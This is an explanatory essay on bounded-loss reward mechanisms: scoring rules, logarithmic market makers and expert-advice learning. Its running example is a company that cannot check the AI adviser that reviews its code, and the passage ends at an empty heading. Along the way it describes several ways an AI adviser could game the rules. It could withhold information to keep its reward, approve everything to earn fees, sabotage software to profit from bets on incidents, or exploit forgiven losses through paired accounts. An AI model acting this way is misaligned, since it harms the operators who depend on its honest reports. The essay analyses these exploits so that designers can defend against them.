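# Designing reward mechanisms with bounded losses against agents smarter than the designer

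## The problem, and three things a designer can lose

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to write rules for people who will respond to them in their own interest. A *mechanism* is a rule by which a *designer* commits in advance to how rewards will depend on what an *agent* reports or does. The designer is the person or body that sets the rule and bears the losses, and the agent is the person or AI system that responds to it. Auctions, bonus schemes and insurance contracts are mechanisms. So is the reward function a developer uses to train an AI system, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats writing one as a mechanism design problem with a single agent. An *incentive* is the difference in reward that the rule creates between one of the agent's actions and another.

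Textbook treatments usually assume the designer knows which actions the agent can take, even when the agent's preferences are private. The problem changes when the agent knows more than the designer or has options the designer never thought of. The designer then cannot predict what the agent will do, but can sometimes prove an upper limit on the loss. Such proofs come from research on automated market makers (rules that always quote a price for bets on an outcome), learning against an opponent, contracts, and limits to optimisation. They bound different losses, and much of the difficulty in applying them to AI is recognising which loss a given proof bounds.

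### A company that cannot check its adviser

Suppose a company runs an online payments service. Its programmers and coding agents propose 100 software changes a week, and the company relies on an AI system, the adviser, to predict which are safe to ship. For each change, the adviser gives a probability that it will run for thirty days without an incident, and the company ships the change if that probability is high enough. The company may rent the adviser from a vendor and pay for its predictions, or it may train its own. Either way, nobody on the staff can tell by reading a change whether the adviser is right. They can only see whether an incident follows within thirty days, and only for the changes they shipped.

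The case closely resembles real systems. Meta's RADAR system merges low-risk code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes the component in which a language model sorts the signals in a change into safe and risky ones, then accepts or rejects the change. It accepts only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes an open-source counterpart that lets an AI reviewer approve changes from maintainers of the machine-learning library PyTorch. A confidence threshold of this kind sets a trade-off between how many changes the system handles and how safe it is, but it doesn't limit the damage a wrong approval can do.

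It is also plausible that the staff cannot judge for themselves. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. About 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. The survey measured opinions, not error rates, and its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review. But Anthropic, which develops such agents, is open about the same condition. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the AI model Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the tool.

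In code review, the agent may outdo the designer mostly in volume and attention, but in some other fields it is plainly more able. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. Both concern linear programming, the task of choosing quantities to get the best total under linear constraints. One solution is an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not grow with the number of digits in the data. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The mathematician Gil Kalai recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that he ran an open online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010, which did not settle it.

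Huiberts accepted the disproof without looking at it because Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, had certified it. A certificate lets a weaker party rely on a stronger one without trusting it. The payments company has no such certificate, because "safe to ship" is not a formal statement that a program can check. The company gets only a number from the adviser, whose judgement is better than its own.

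### Why a proof about every behaviour is attractive

Designers ordinarily choose a reward rule by predicting how the agent will respond to each candidate and taking the one with the best predicted result. This method is only as good as the predictions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) explains why it often works badly by comparing a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, but nobody writes one. Drafters fail to think of some contingencies, decide that others are not worth the effort, and leave out whatever an enforcer could not verify. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. The paper adds that a sufficiently strategic AI system that expects a human to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the reward it has. A more capable agent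 is better at finding gaps in its reward function, so the designer's predictions are likely to be least accurate for the most capable agents.

A worst-case analysis does without the prediction. Write L(r, a, s) for the designer's loss under rule r when the agent behaves in way a and outside events turn out as s. The *worst case* of the rule is the largest value that this loss can take:

W(r) = the maximum of L(r, a, s) over every a in A and every s in S,

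where A is the set of things the agent might do and S the set of things that might happen. A *guarantee* is a proof that W(r) is no greater than some stated number. It is common to describe the maximum as the choice of an *adversary*, an imaginary opponent who picks a and s so as to hurt the designer as much as possible. The term implies nothing about the real agent's character. A hostile adviser, a careless one and an honest one that happens to be mistaken all pick from the same set A, and the proof covers each of them.

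The main attraction of the definition is that it doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence or aims. If the vendor replaces the adviser with a much stronger model, the new model may find the most damaging behaviour in A more quickly, but the maximum already included that behaviour, so the company does not have to redo the proof.

It does have to be right about A. Suppose the new adviser can break into the company's accounting system and credit itself. A sound proof about verdicts would not cover that. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) identifies unknown actions as one of the features special to AI agents, meaning that the designer knows neither which actions the agent can execute nor what the agent knows about the world. A guarantee is therefore easiest to trust when it concerns a quantity that the designer controls directly. The company can limit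 what it pays without knowing anything about the adviser's abilities, as long as it keeps control of the bank account. It has no comparable control over what a shipped change will do to its customers.

### Payments, harm and shortfall

"Bounded loss" can refer to three different quantities, and a proof about one of them is easy to mistake for a proof about another.

*Payments* are what the designer gives the agent under the rule. *Harm* is the damage from the agent's actions, or from the designer's actions on the agent's advice. *Shortfall* is how far the designer's result falls below some benchmark, such as the result under perfect advice.

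Some invented figures for the payments company show how much they can differ. If the company ships a change on the adviser's word and the change runs for thirty days without an incident, the company pays the adviser $10. Otherwise it pays nothing. With 100 changes a week, the weekly bill cannot exceed $1,000. Suppose that in one week 95 of the changes are sound and worth $2,000 each to the company, and the other five are faulty and worth nothing. One of the faulty changes will expose customer records six weeks later, at a cost of $5 million.

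| What the adviser does | Payments | Harm | Shortfall against perfect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the 95 sound changes only | $950 | $0 | $0 |
| Approves the 95 sound changes and the one that exposes records | $960 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,010 |
| Rejects everything | $0 | $0 | $189,050 |

The cap on payments holds in every row, but in the second row it does little to limit the company's loss. The company has lost $5 million, and it has paid the adviser $10 more than it would have paid a faultless one, because the flaw came to light after the thirty days were over. The $5 million is an assumption. A worse leak would cost more, and nothing in the payment rule would prevent it. To cap the harm, the company would have to limit something other than payments, such as what a shipped change can affect.

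The adviser in the third row has the opposite fault. It rejects everything, so the company pays it nothing and suffers no harm, but forgoes a week of improvements worth $190,000, or $189,050 after the fees for perfect advice. This adviser would satisfy a designer who asks only for low payments and low harm.

The last column overlaps with the column for harm, since damage is one way to fall short of a benchmark, so adding the two would count the same money twice. It also depends entirely on the benchmark. The adviser that rejects everything does badly compared with perfect advice. But in this week it does as well as the better of two fixed policies, shipping every change and shipping none, because shipping every change would have let the leak through. Researchers who study repeated decisions use a benchmark of this second type and call the shortfall *regret*. Low regret can be a real achievement,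 but the company may still earn far less than it would have with good advice.

The line between harm and shortfall also depends on a convention about omissions. Suppose one of the rejected changes was a security fix, and thieves later exploit the hole it would have closed. The definitions above count the theft as shortfall because the adviser's verdict left the software unchanged, but the victims might reasonably call it harm. Anyone proving a ceiling on losses needs to settle the convention first.

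### Money, permissions and training signals

The reward in the table is money, as it often is in economics. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the parties to a contract can also enforce it through social sanctions or by cutting off a valuable relationship. Rewards for AI agents vary even more. Bergemann and colleagues use the same mathematical object, a schedule that assigns a number to each action, to describe two different practices. The numbers are graded in post-training, the stage of development in which a developer reinforces desired behaviour. They are all-or-nothing when a user decides which parts of a computer an AI system may operate, and a forbidden action then has a reward of minus infinity.

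In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the agent receives its own payoff from the outcome plus the reward, while the human receives only the value of the outcome, with no deduction for the reward. This is the right accounting for a training signal, because a developer can add 1,000 points to every score in a training run without paying anything. If the agent simply picks the best-rewarded action, the added points don't change its incentives either, because those depend on differences between rewards. In one application, Bergemann and colleagues even treat rewards as both free and unbounded.

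This removes much of the appeal of some well-known guarantees. If the payments company trains its own adviser, a theorem that total reward never exceeds 1,000 limits points rather than money. The payments column of the table disappears, and the harm column stays the same. Without the fees, the shortfalls barely change, becoming $5,000,000 in the second row and $190,000 in the third. A payment formula may still be worth using as a training signal if it gives the adviser a reason to report honest probabilities, but that benefit comes from the shape of the formula and doesn't depend on the ceiling on total reward.

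A cap on payments does matter when the company pays real money, as when it rents the adviser and the vendor invoices for each verdict. A cap can also matter when the reward stands for something scarce, which could be computing time or human attention. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a team that tries to minimize human review time without increasing the number of incidents or of changes it has to undo. If the company rewarded good forecasts by letting an adviser spend reviewers' hours, it would need to know the most hours it could owe.

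Permissions are a less obvious case. Suppose a good record earns the adviser the right to ship 20 changes a week without human review. The designer pays nothing when granting that right, and any loss would come later, from harm the changes do. Limiting permissions is therefore useful for a different reason than limiting fees, because it shrinks the set A of things the agent can do, and with it the worst case over that set. How much the worst case shrinks depends on what the 20 changes can do, since one was enough to cause the $5 million loss in the table.

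### Conservative and ambitious designs

A *conservative design* is a rule that the designer chooses to keep the worst-case value of a specified loss as low as possible. It requires few assumptions about the agent's aims, but the designer usually gets less from a well-behaved agent than that agent could have delivered.

An *ambitious design* is a rule meant to reach or approach the *first best*, the outcome that would follow if the agent shared the designer's aims and used everything it knew. Such a design relies on assumptions about the agent's preferences, beliefs or abilities, and if those are false, its guarantee may not hold at all.

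The payments company would be conservative if it let the adviser approve only changes to the wording of help pages, whatever probabilities the adviser gave for other changes. It would be ambitious if it tried to design rewards that made it best for the adviser to report everything it knows, and then shipped whatever the adviser approved. Economists have long known that such rewards are hard to design. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's summary of the theory of contracts with hidden information, the first best is sometimes achievable but in general is not. Recent theoretical work on mechanisms for AI agents does achieve it in some deliberately simple models.

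*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) analyses an intermediate case, in which payment rules keep agents truthful even when the designer's statistical picture of them is somewhat wrong. A wider margin for error requires larger payments, and no rule can keep agents truthful under every possible picture. The designer can start with a wide margin and narrow it as data come in, gradually approaching the rule that would be optimal if the picture were exact. This depends on early data being a fair guide to later behaviour, which is a reasonable assumption for a crowd of ordinary forecasters but much less so for an adviser that knows the company is watching.

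## Paying for forecasts with a fixed maximum loss

The $10 rule caps the payments company's weekly bill, but it gives the adviser no reason to be honest. An approval can earn the fee and never costs the adviser anything, so approving everything is the most profitable policy. The company would do better with a rule that still has a ceiling but pays the adviser most for reporting its honest probability.

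### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is a formula that pays for a probability forecast after the event. Suppose the event has n possible outcomes, a forecaster reports the probabilities p = (p₁, …, pₙ), and outcome i occurs. The forecaster then receives sᵢ(p), which may be negative. The rule is *proper* if, by the forecaster's own beliefs, no other report has a higher expected payment than the honest one. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, give two common examples:

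logarithmic: sᵢ(p) = b ln pᵢ

quadratic: sᵢ(p) = b (2pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ²)

The positive number b sets the scale of the payments.

Calculus shows why the logarithmic rule is proper. Suppose there are two outcomes, and a forecaster believes the first has probability m and reports p. The expected payment is b[m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p)]. Its slope in p is b[m/p − (1 − m)/(1 − p)], which is positive when p is below m and negative when p is above it, so the expected payment is highest when p = m. This proof applies to a forecaster who maximises expected money and has no other stake in the outcome.

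Scoring rules work well with one forecaster, but with several, the designer pays each of them and gets several different numbers. A betting market produces a single number, but it needs people on both sides of each bet. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, the economist Hanson (2003) points out that such a market fails when one person knows something about an event and all the others know that they themselves know nothing about it. Nobody will bet against the expert, so the price never reflects what the expert knows. A designer whose adviser is much more able than anyone else faces the same problem, so somebody has to take the losing side of the bets on purpose.

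### A market maker built from a scoring rule

Hanson's solution is the *market scoring rule*. The designer posts an opening forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. The trader who does this receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one, so their net payoff if outcome i occurs is sᵢ(new) − sᵢ(old). The trader has no control over the old forecast, so under a proper rule, honest reporting still maximizes the expected payoff from a single trade. Under the logarithmic rule, the payoff is b ln(new pᵢ / old pᵢ).

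In practice it is easier to run the logarithmic version as a shop that sells shares. A share in outcome i pays $1 if i occurs and nothing otherwise. If the shop has sold qᵢ shares in each outcome i, it keeps track of one number, the *cost function*:

C(q) = b ln Σᵢ exp(qᵢ/b)

A trader who changes the totals from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase is the slope of C,

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b),

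and these prices are positive and add up to 1, so anyone can read them as probabilities. The two versions are equivalent because b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q). The number b is now the *liquidity parameter*, which sets how much money it takes to move the price.

Suppose the company opens a market on one software change with b = 1,000 and two outcomes, "clean" and "incident". It has sold no shares, so both prices are 0.5. An adviser who believes the change has a 0.9 chance of running cleanly buys 2,197 "clean" shares, which raises their price to 0.9. The shares cost 1,000 ln 10 − 1,000 ln 2, or $1,609. If the change runs cleanly, they pay $2,197 and the adviser earns $588. If there is an incident, the adviser loses the $1,609.

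The adviser expects a profit of 0.9 × 588 − 0.1 × 1,609, or $368. Stopping at 0.8 would lower it to $331, and continuing to 0.99 would lower it to $224. Overconfidence is the more expensive mistake here because the last shares cost almost a dollar each and pay nothing if there is an incident.

### Why the loss has a ceiling

Suppose traders make T trades and outcome i then occurs. Write pᵢ(t) for the price of outcome i after trade t, with pᵢ(0) as the opening price. The designer's total payment is

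[b ln pᵢ(1) − b ln pᵢ(0)] + [b ln pᵢ(2) − b ln pᵢ(1)] + … + [b ln pᵢ(T) − b ln pᵢ(T−1)].

Every price between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so those terms cancel and the sum reduces to b ln pᵢ(T) − b ln pᵢ(0). No price can exceed 1, so the first term is at most zero. If the market opened with equal prices of 1/n, the second term adds b ln n. The designer therefore never loses more than b ln n, which is about $693 with b = 1,000 and two outcomes.

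Three trades in the company's market show the cancellation at work.

| Trader | Price of "clean" | Payoff if clean | Payoff if incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 to 0.90 | +$588 | −$1,609 |
| B | 0.90 to 0.99 | +$95 | −$2,303 |
| C | 0.99 to 0.60 | −$501 | +$3,689 |
| All three (the company's cost) | 0.50 to 0.60 | $182 | −$223 |

If there is an incident, C collects $3,689, more than five times the company's maximum loss. A and B pay all of it, and the company gains $223.

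The bound does not depend on the number of trades, T, or on the traders' beliefs and abilities. A trader who knows the outcome for certain can push its price towards 1 and collect almost $693, and a far more intelligent trader can collect no more. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that the market maker avoids bankruptcy even if traders are perfectly informed. An agent also gains nothing by splitting an order into pieces or trading through a hundred accounts, because the total cost is the same. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2010) proves a converse, that if the price of a bundle of shares never depends on how the buyer splits the purchase, the market maker must be charging according to some cost function.

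The incentive to be honest is a weaker guarantee than the limit on losses, because it applies only to a trader who thinks about one trade at a time. An agent that expects to trade again might post a misleading price, wait for others to follow it, and then profit by correcting it. The designer's loss still stays below b ln n, but the price will be wrong for a while.

The ceiling also applies to each question separately, so with 100 changes a week, the company could owe $69,300. Setting b to about 14.4 would cap each market at $10 and restore the old limit of $1,000. The company also needs to control who can open a market. If the coding agents that propose changes could also bet on them, they could submit thousands of trivial edits they know are safe and collect nearly the full amount on each.

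### Opening prices

A more accurate opening price makes the trivial edits less profitable. If outcome i occurs, the designer loses at most b ln(1/pᵢ(0)), where pᵢ(0) is that outcome's opening price. Suppose the company knows that about 95% of changes run cleanly and opens at 0.95, still with b = 1,000. An agent that knows a change is safe can now earn only $51, but the company's maximum loss if there is an incident rises to $2,996.

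The best opening prices therefore depend on whether the designer wants to minimise the worst-case loss or the expected payment. Equal prices give the lowest worst case, $693. But Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that a designer minimises the expected payment by opening at its own beliefs. The most it can then expect to pay is b times the entropy of those beliefs, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how uncertain they are. At an opening price of 0.95, this is $199 if the 95% figure is right. Compared with equal prices, opening at 0.95 cuts the expected payment by more than two thirds but makes the worst-case loss more than four times as large.

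### The general result

The logarithmic rule is one member of a large family. Abernethy and colleagues write the cost function as

C(q) = the maximum of x · q − R(x) over all allowed price vectors x,

where R is a strictly convex function called the *conjugate* of C. For a market built from a scoring rule, R(x) is simply the score that an honest forecaster with beliefs x expects to receive. The worst-case loss is at most the largest value of R at a certain outcome minus the smallest value of R anywhere.

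If traders hold q when outcome i occurs, the designer owes qᵢ and has collected C(q) − C(0), so the designer's loss is qᵢ − C(q) + C(0). Because C(q) is a maximum, it is at least qᵢ − R(i), where R(i) is the value of R when outcome i is certain. C(0) equals minus the smallest value of R. The loss is therefore at most R(i) minus that smallest value.

For the logarithmic rule, R(x) = b Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ. This is 0 when one outcome is certain and −b ln n when all are equally likely, so the loss is again at most b ln n. For the quadratic rule, R(x) = b Σ xᵢ², which ranges from b/n to b, so the loss is at most b(n − 1)/n. The result also covers events with infinitely many outcomes. In one of Abernethy and colleagues' examples, traders use three securities, one for each coordinate, to bet on where a falling satellite will land, and the designer can set the maximum loss to any positive amount.

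*Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) does the same calculation for a market with any opening state. The maximum loss is the largest possible difference between what the market maker owes traders and what it has collected from them, over every outcome and every total that traders could hold.

The market maker's price must be free to approach certainty, because the rising price is what stops further sales. A company that distrusts extreme forecasts could easily break this requirement as a precaution, by never letting the market maker quote more than 0.95. Once a change looks almost certain to run cleanly, traders can then buy unlimited shares at 95 cents, and the company loses 5 cents on each if the change does run cleanly. Abernethy and colleagues proved more generally that the worst-case loss is infinite if the allowed prices leave out the payoffs of any possible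 outcome.

### Agents that cannot pay

The telescoping sum limits the company's loss only if traders who lose pay what they owe. Suppose the company lets advisers settle up afterwards and forgives those who have no money. An operator opens two accounts. One moves the price from 0.5 to 0.99, and the other moves it back to 0.5. If the change causes no incident, the first account earns $683 and the second defaults on the same amount. If it does cause an incident, the second account earns $3,912 and the first defaults. The operator makes at least $683 without knowing anything about the change and can repeat this as often as it likes, so the company's total loss no longer has a ceiling.

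Forgiving an adviser's losses, a protection economists call *limited liability*, also removes its incentive to be honest, even with a single account. An adviser that keeps its gains and never pays its losses does best by reporting near-certainty in whichever outcome it thinks is more likely.

Hanson's remedy is to make each trader show that it can pay, for example by depositing its largest possible loss in advance. A shop that sells shares for cash does this automatically, since a buyer can't lose more than the purchase price. An AI system with no money of its own needs someone else, such as its vendor, to pay the deposit. Under the logarithmic rule, the deposit has no upper limit. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9 requires a deposit of $1,609, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.99 requires $3,912 and to 0.999 requires $6,215.

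Limited funds distort the price even when everybody pays. An adviser with $500 that believes the chance is 0.9 can move the price only from 0.5 to about 0.70, and the company can't tell it from a rich adviser that believes the chance is 0.70. Additional traders reduce the distortion. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) gives conditions under which two traders with the same beliefs move the price exactly as far as one trader with their combined budget. A generalised form of the logarithmic rule has this property, but the quadratic rule does not. In the company's market, a second adviser with $500 and the same belief would bring the price to 0.82.

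With two outcomes, the final price lies between the old price and the trader's belief, so the only possible error is that the price moves too little. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) shows that this fails in more complicated markets. When a market covers two yes-or-no events that traders take to be independent, no smooth market scoring rule makes a trader with a limited budget move the forecast straight towards its belief. The designer then can't recover the belief just by extending the line from the old forecast to the new one.

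Under the quadratic rule, a finite deposit can cover any loss a trader might make. With b = 1,000 and two outcomes, the company's maximum loss is $500. A trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.9 earns $480 or loses $1,120, and the most any trader can lose from an opening price of 0.5 is $1,500, by reporting certainty and being wrong. The company could therefore lend a penniless adviser a $1,500 stake to cover every possible report. If the adviser keeps whatever remains, the company's maximum outlay becomes $2,000, the stake plus $500 in winnings. Each further adviser would need a separate stake, so the maximum outlay would rise with the number of advisers.

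The logarithmic rule also has an advantage that the quadratic rule lacks. Suppose one market covers several related changes, and an adviser bets that change A will fail if change B fails. The bet carries no risk on whether B fails, and under the logarithmic rule it does not change the market's probability that B fails. Hanson proved that with three or more outcomes, no other market scoring rule always has this property.

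### How much money to put up

A small b keeps the maximum loss low, but it also makes the market less useful. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2007) defines a market's *instantaneous liquidity* as the reciprocal of the slope of the price, which is the number of shares a trader must buy per unit of price movement. For the logarithmic rule it equals b/(p(1 − p)). With b = 1,000 and a price of 0.5, a trader needs about 40 shares, or $20, to move the price by one cent. With b = 14.4, about 29 cents is enough, so a careless trader with little money can make the forecast nearly worthless until someone corrects it.

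The low ceiling also limits what an adviser can earn by being right. If properly checking a software change takes $50 of computing and the market pays at most $10, no profit-seeking vendor will run the check. The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats b as the price the designer pays for information. The designer should set it according to how much the question matters, and might lower it once a key fact becomes public and the answer needs less work. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* analyses market makers that reduce the reward this way and shows that the ceiling set by the initial cost function still holds.

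Chen and Pennock proved that, among smooth cost functions that treat the outcomes alike, none is more liquid at every price than another with the same maximum loss. A graph with the number of shares sold in one outcome on the horizontal axis and their price on the vertical axis shows why. If that outcome occurs, a share sold at price p costs the designer 1 − p, so the maximum loss is the area between the price curve and the horizontal line at 1. If a market is more liquid at every price, its curve approaches 1 more slowly, which leaves a larger area above it. Two different market makers with the same maximum loss must therefore each be more liquid than the other at some prices.

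The choice of cost function determines the prices at which the market is most liquid. Chen and Pennock compare the logarithmic scoring rule with a market maker that behaves like a trader with logarithmic utility for money. For the same maximum loss, the logarithmic scoring rule is more liquid when prices are near 0.5, and the log-utility market maker is more liquid when they are near 0 or 1. The log-utility market maker might suit a company whose changes are nearly all very likely to be safe.

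Chen and Pennock also found the lowest possible loss ceiling for a given minimum liquidity ρ. It is (n − 1)²ρ/(2n²) for n outcomes, or ρ/8 for two. The logarithmic rule with b = 1,000 has a minimum liquidity of 4,000, so the lowest possible ceiling is $500, and its actual ceiling of $693 is 39% higher. The quadratic rule with the same b has a liquidity of 4,000 at every price and a ceiling of $500. The extra $193 under the logarithmic rule pays for greater liquidity at extreme prices.

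### Newer designs

*Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (Nueve and Waggoner, 2025) tries to improve on these terms by changing the fee. In an ordinary cost-function market, a trader pays the current price for each share plus an implicit charge for moving the price. The proposed market replaces that charge with a simpler one, which is proportional to the square of the order's size and never smaller than the original. For any fixed list of trades, the designer therefore loses no more than in the ordinary market.

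The larger fee makes agents stop trading before the price reaches their belief. In the company's example, an adviser who gives "clean" a probability of 0.9 would buy 400 "clean" shares and sell 400 "incident" shares, paying $160 instead of the $78 the ordinary market charges. This would move the price to 0.69, where the adviser would stop. A second adviser with the same belief would move it to 0.77, and a third to 0.81. Nueve and Waggoner proved that a sequence of such traders eventually brings the price to their shared belief, but a designer can no longer treat the price after one trade as an honest report.

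The saving also depends on agents placing large orders. Dividing an order into K equal slices divides the total fee by K, which a sophisticated agent will notice. With very thin slices, the designer's loss approaches that of the ordinary market, so the worst-case loss over all possible lists of trades remains b ln n. The saving comes from traders who do not slice their orders. Nueve and Waggoner also sketch a version whose liquidity grows with trading volume, but they do not prove a bound on its worst-case loss.

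*Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a market maker whose liquidity rises and falls during trading. It blends M cost functions with different values of b and adjusts their weights with an online learning algorithm. The pairing is natural because Chen and Vaughan proved that cost-function markets are equivalent to a class of such algorithms. If the market opens with no shares sold, the loss is at most the maximum loss of the most liquid cost function plus (1/β) ln M, where β controls how sharply the blend favours the costlier functions. For two logarithmic markets with b = 100 and b = 1,000, and β = 0.1, the loss is at most about $700.

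The design lets the designer offer high liquidity when trading is balanced and withdraw it when one-sided buying builds up a large potential payout, as happened in the paper's simulations, but it doesn't lower the worst-case loss. It also charges traders a fee when a change of weights could lower the cost function, which can make small corrections unprofitable. The learning guarantee concerns a score that combines price movement with potential payout, so it doesn't show that the forecasts become more accurate. The simulations were also simple, with two outcomes and two member markets.

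*ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) addresses bets on combinations of events. The company might want these because two changes to the same database could fail together. M yes-or-no events have 2^M joint outcomes, but under the logarithmic rule the maximum loss is only b ln 2^M = M b ln 2, the same as for M separate markets. Hanson made this point in 2007 and identified computation as the obstacle. Abernethy and colleagues cite a proof that even bets on pairs of events are #P-hard to price under the logarithmic rule, which means that no polynomial-time method for pricing them is known.

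ParlayMarket makes the computation manageable by tracking only the individual events and the correlations between pairs. For 100 events, this takes 5,050 numbers instead of 2^100. A trade on any combination updates all of these numbers, and therefore every price. In the paper's analysis, the expected loss grows at most with the square of M, plus a steady amount for each round of trading.

That result is of a different kind from Hanson's. It holds on average, and it assumes that traders arrive at random and trade on either an accurate or a noisy view of the events. The steady amount also accumulates, so the designer's loss again depends on the number of trades, a dependence the telescoping sum had removed. Rana and colleagues tested the system on past trades from the exchange Kalshi, where it worked well for quoting prices. An agent looking for weaknesses in the pairwise approximation would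 be a much harder test, and the theorem does not cover that case.

### When the cap applies

The logarithmic ceiling on the loss requires few assumptions, but somebody has to observe the outcome. Hanson assumes that people can verify it afterwards with little controversy. The company can do so only for the changes it ships. A rejected change produces no outcome to settle its market, and if the company uses a reviewer's judgment instead, the adviser will earn the most by predicting that judgment.

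The agent must also be unable to influence the outcome. An adviser that can edit the software could buy "incident" shares and then cause an incident. The company would still pay no more than its ceiling, but the adviser could earn that full amount through sabotage. In the market that opens at 0.95, sabotage could earn up to $2,996, compared with $51 for correctly predicting that a change is safe.

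The ceiling limits only the payments, not the harm done if the company ships a faulty change because the market price was high.

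## Limiting total mistakes over many decisions

*Online learning* is the study of algorithms that decide, see the result and adjust before deciding again. Researchers in this field have proved limits on how much worse the company does, over a long series of decisions, than if it had always followed whichever adviser turned out to be best.

### Learning from expert advice

Suppose the company rents ten advisers instead of one, and every software change goes through four steps:

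1. Each adviser recommends shipping or rejecting the change.
2. The company draws one adviser at random, using probabilities it has set beforehand, and follows that adviser's recommendation.
3. The company finds out what each adviser's recommendation cost or would have cost, as a loss between 0 and 1.
4. The company revises the probabilities for the next change.

In the simplest version, a wrong recommendation has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. The company's regret after T changes is its total loss minus the total loss of the best adviser. The theory assumes nothing about where the losses come from, so the advisers may be incompetent or colluding, and an opponent may choose the losses.

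Arora, Hazan and Kale point out in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* that following the majority fails if most advisers are wrong every time. Following the adviser with the best record so far can be just as bad. In an example from Chen and Vaughan, one adviser starts with a loss of 1/2 and another with a loss of 0. They then take turns being wrong, beginning with the one that is ahead. The adviser with the better record is always the next to be wrong, so the company loses every time, although each adviser is wrong only half the time.

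Any predictable rule has this weakness. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, considers an opponent who knows which of two advisers the company will follow, and who makes that adviser wrong and the other right in every round. Over T rounds, the company's loss is T, while the better adviser's is at most T/2. Choosing the adviser at random solves the problem, provided the opponent must set each round's losses before that round's draw. The opponent may still know the probabilities and every past draw.

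The standard algorithm is *multiplicative weights*. Every adviser begins with a weight of 1. After each round, the company multiplies adviser i's weight by exp(−ηℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is that adviser's loss and η is a small positive number, the *learning rate*. It follows each adviser with a probability proportional to the adviser's weight. With N advisers,

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

If η is small, the company takes a long time to find the best adviser, which makes the first term large. If η is large, it overreacts to chance, which makes the second term large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes

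expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this theorem from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi and extends it to losses larger than 1. If the largest possible loss is ρ and the company adjusts η to match, the bound becomes ρ times as large.

At 100 changes a week, the company makes 10,000 decisions in 100 weeks. With ten advisers, the regret is at most √(10,000 × 2.303 / 2), or about 107 wrong decisions, which is 1.1% of the total. If the best adviser is wrong 300 times, the company's expected number of wrong decisions is at most 407. The learning rate is 0.043, so each wrong recommendation lowers an adviser's weight by about 4%. An adviser with 100 more errors than the best one has 1.4% of the best adviser's weight.

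The proof follows the sum of all the weights, W, which starts at N. Suppose the company's expected loss in a round is m. The update multiplies W by the average of exp(−ηℓᵢ) under the company's probabilities, and a standard inequality due to Hoeffding shows that this average is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8). If the company's expected losses add up to L over T rounds, then

ln W ≤ ln N − ηL + η²T/8.

But W is at least as large as the best adviser's weight, which is exp(−ηL\*) if that adviser's total loss is L\*. So −ηL\* can't exceed the right-hand side, and rearranging gives the bound on L − L\*. Informally, the company can't lose much without W shrinking, and W can't shrink much unless even the best adviser has often been wrong. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a shorter proof that avoids Hoeffding's inequality, but its bound is twice as large.

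No algorithm can do much better. Suppose a fair coin decides every loss. On average, any method will then be wrong 5,000 times in 10,000, but the luckiest of ten advisers will be wrong about 77 fewer times. As T and N grow, this gap approaches √(T ln N / 2), which is also the upper bound.

Adding advisers raises the bound slowly, because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm. A million advisers would raise it from 107 to 263. Not knowing T in advance also raises the bound only a little. For a learning rate that falls over time, *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N), which is 152 in the example.

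If the company sees only the loss of the adviser it followed, the bound in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* rises to √(2NT ln N), or 679. The company gets even less feedback than that, because it never learns whether a rejected change would have run cleanly. In a foreword to Orabona's book, Cesa-Bianchi compares such cases to a spam filter that gets users' feedback only on the emails it lets through. To learn anything from its rejections, the company would have to try out some of the rejected changes, perhaps on a copy of the service with no customers.

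### Market makers and learners

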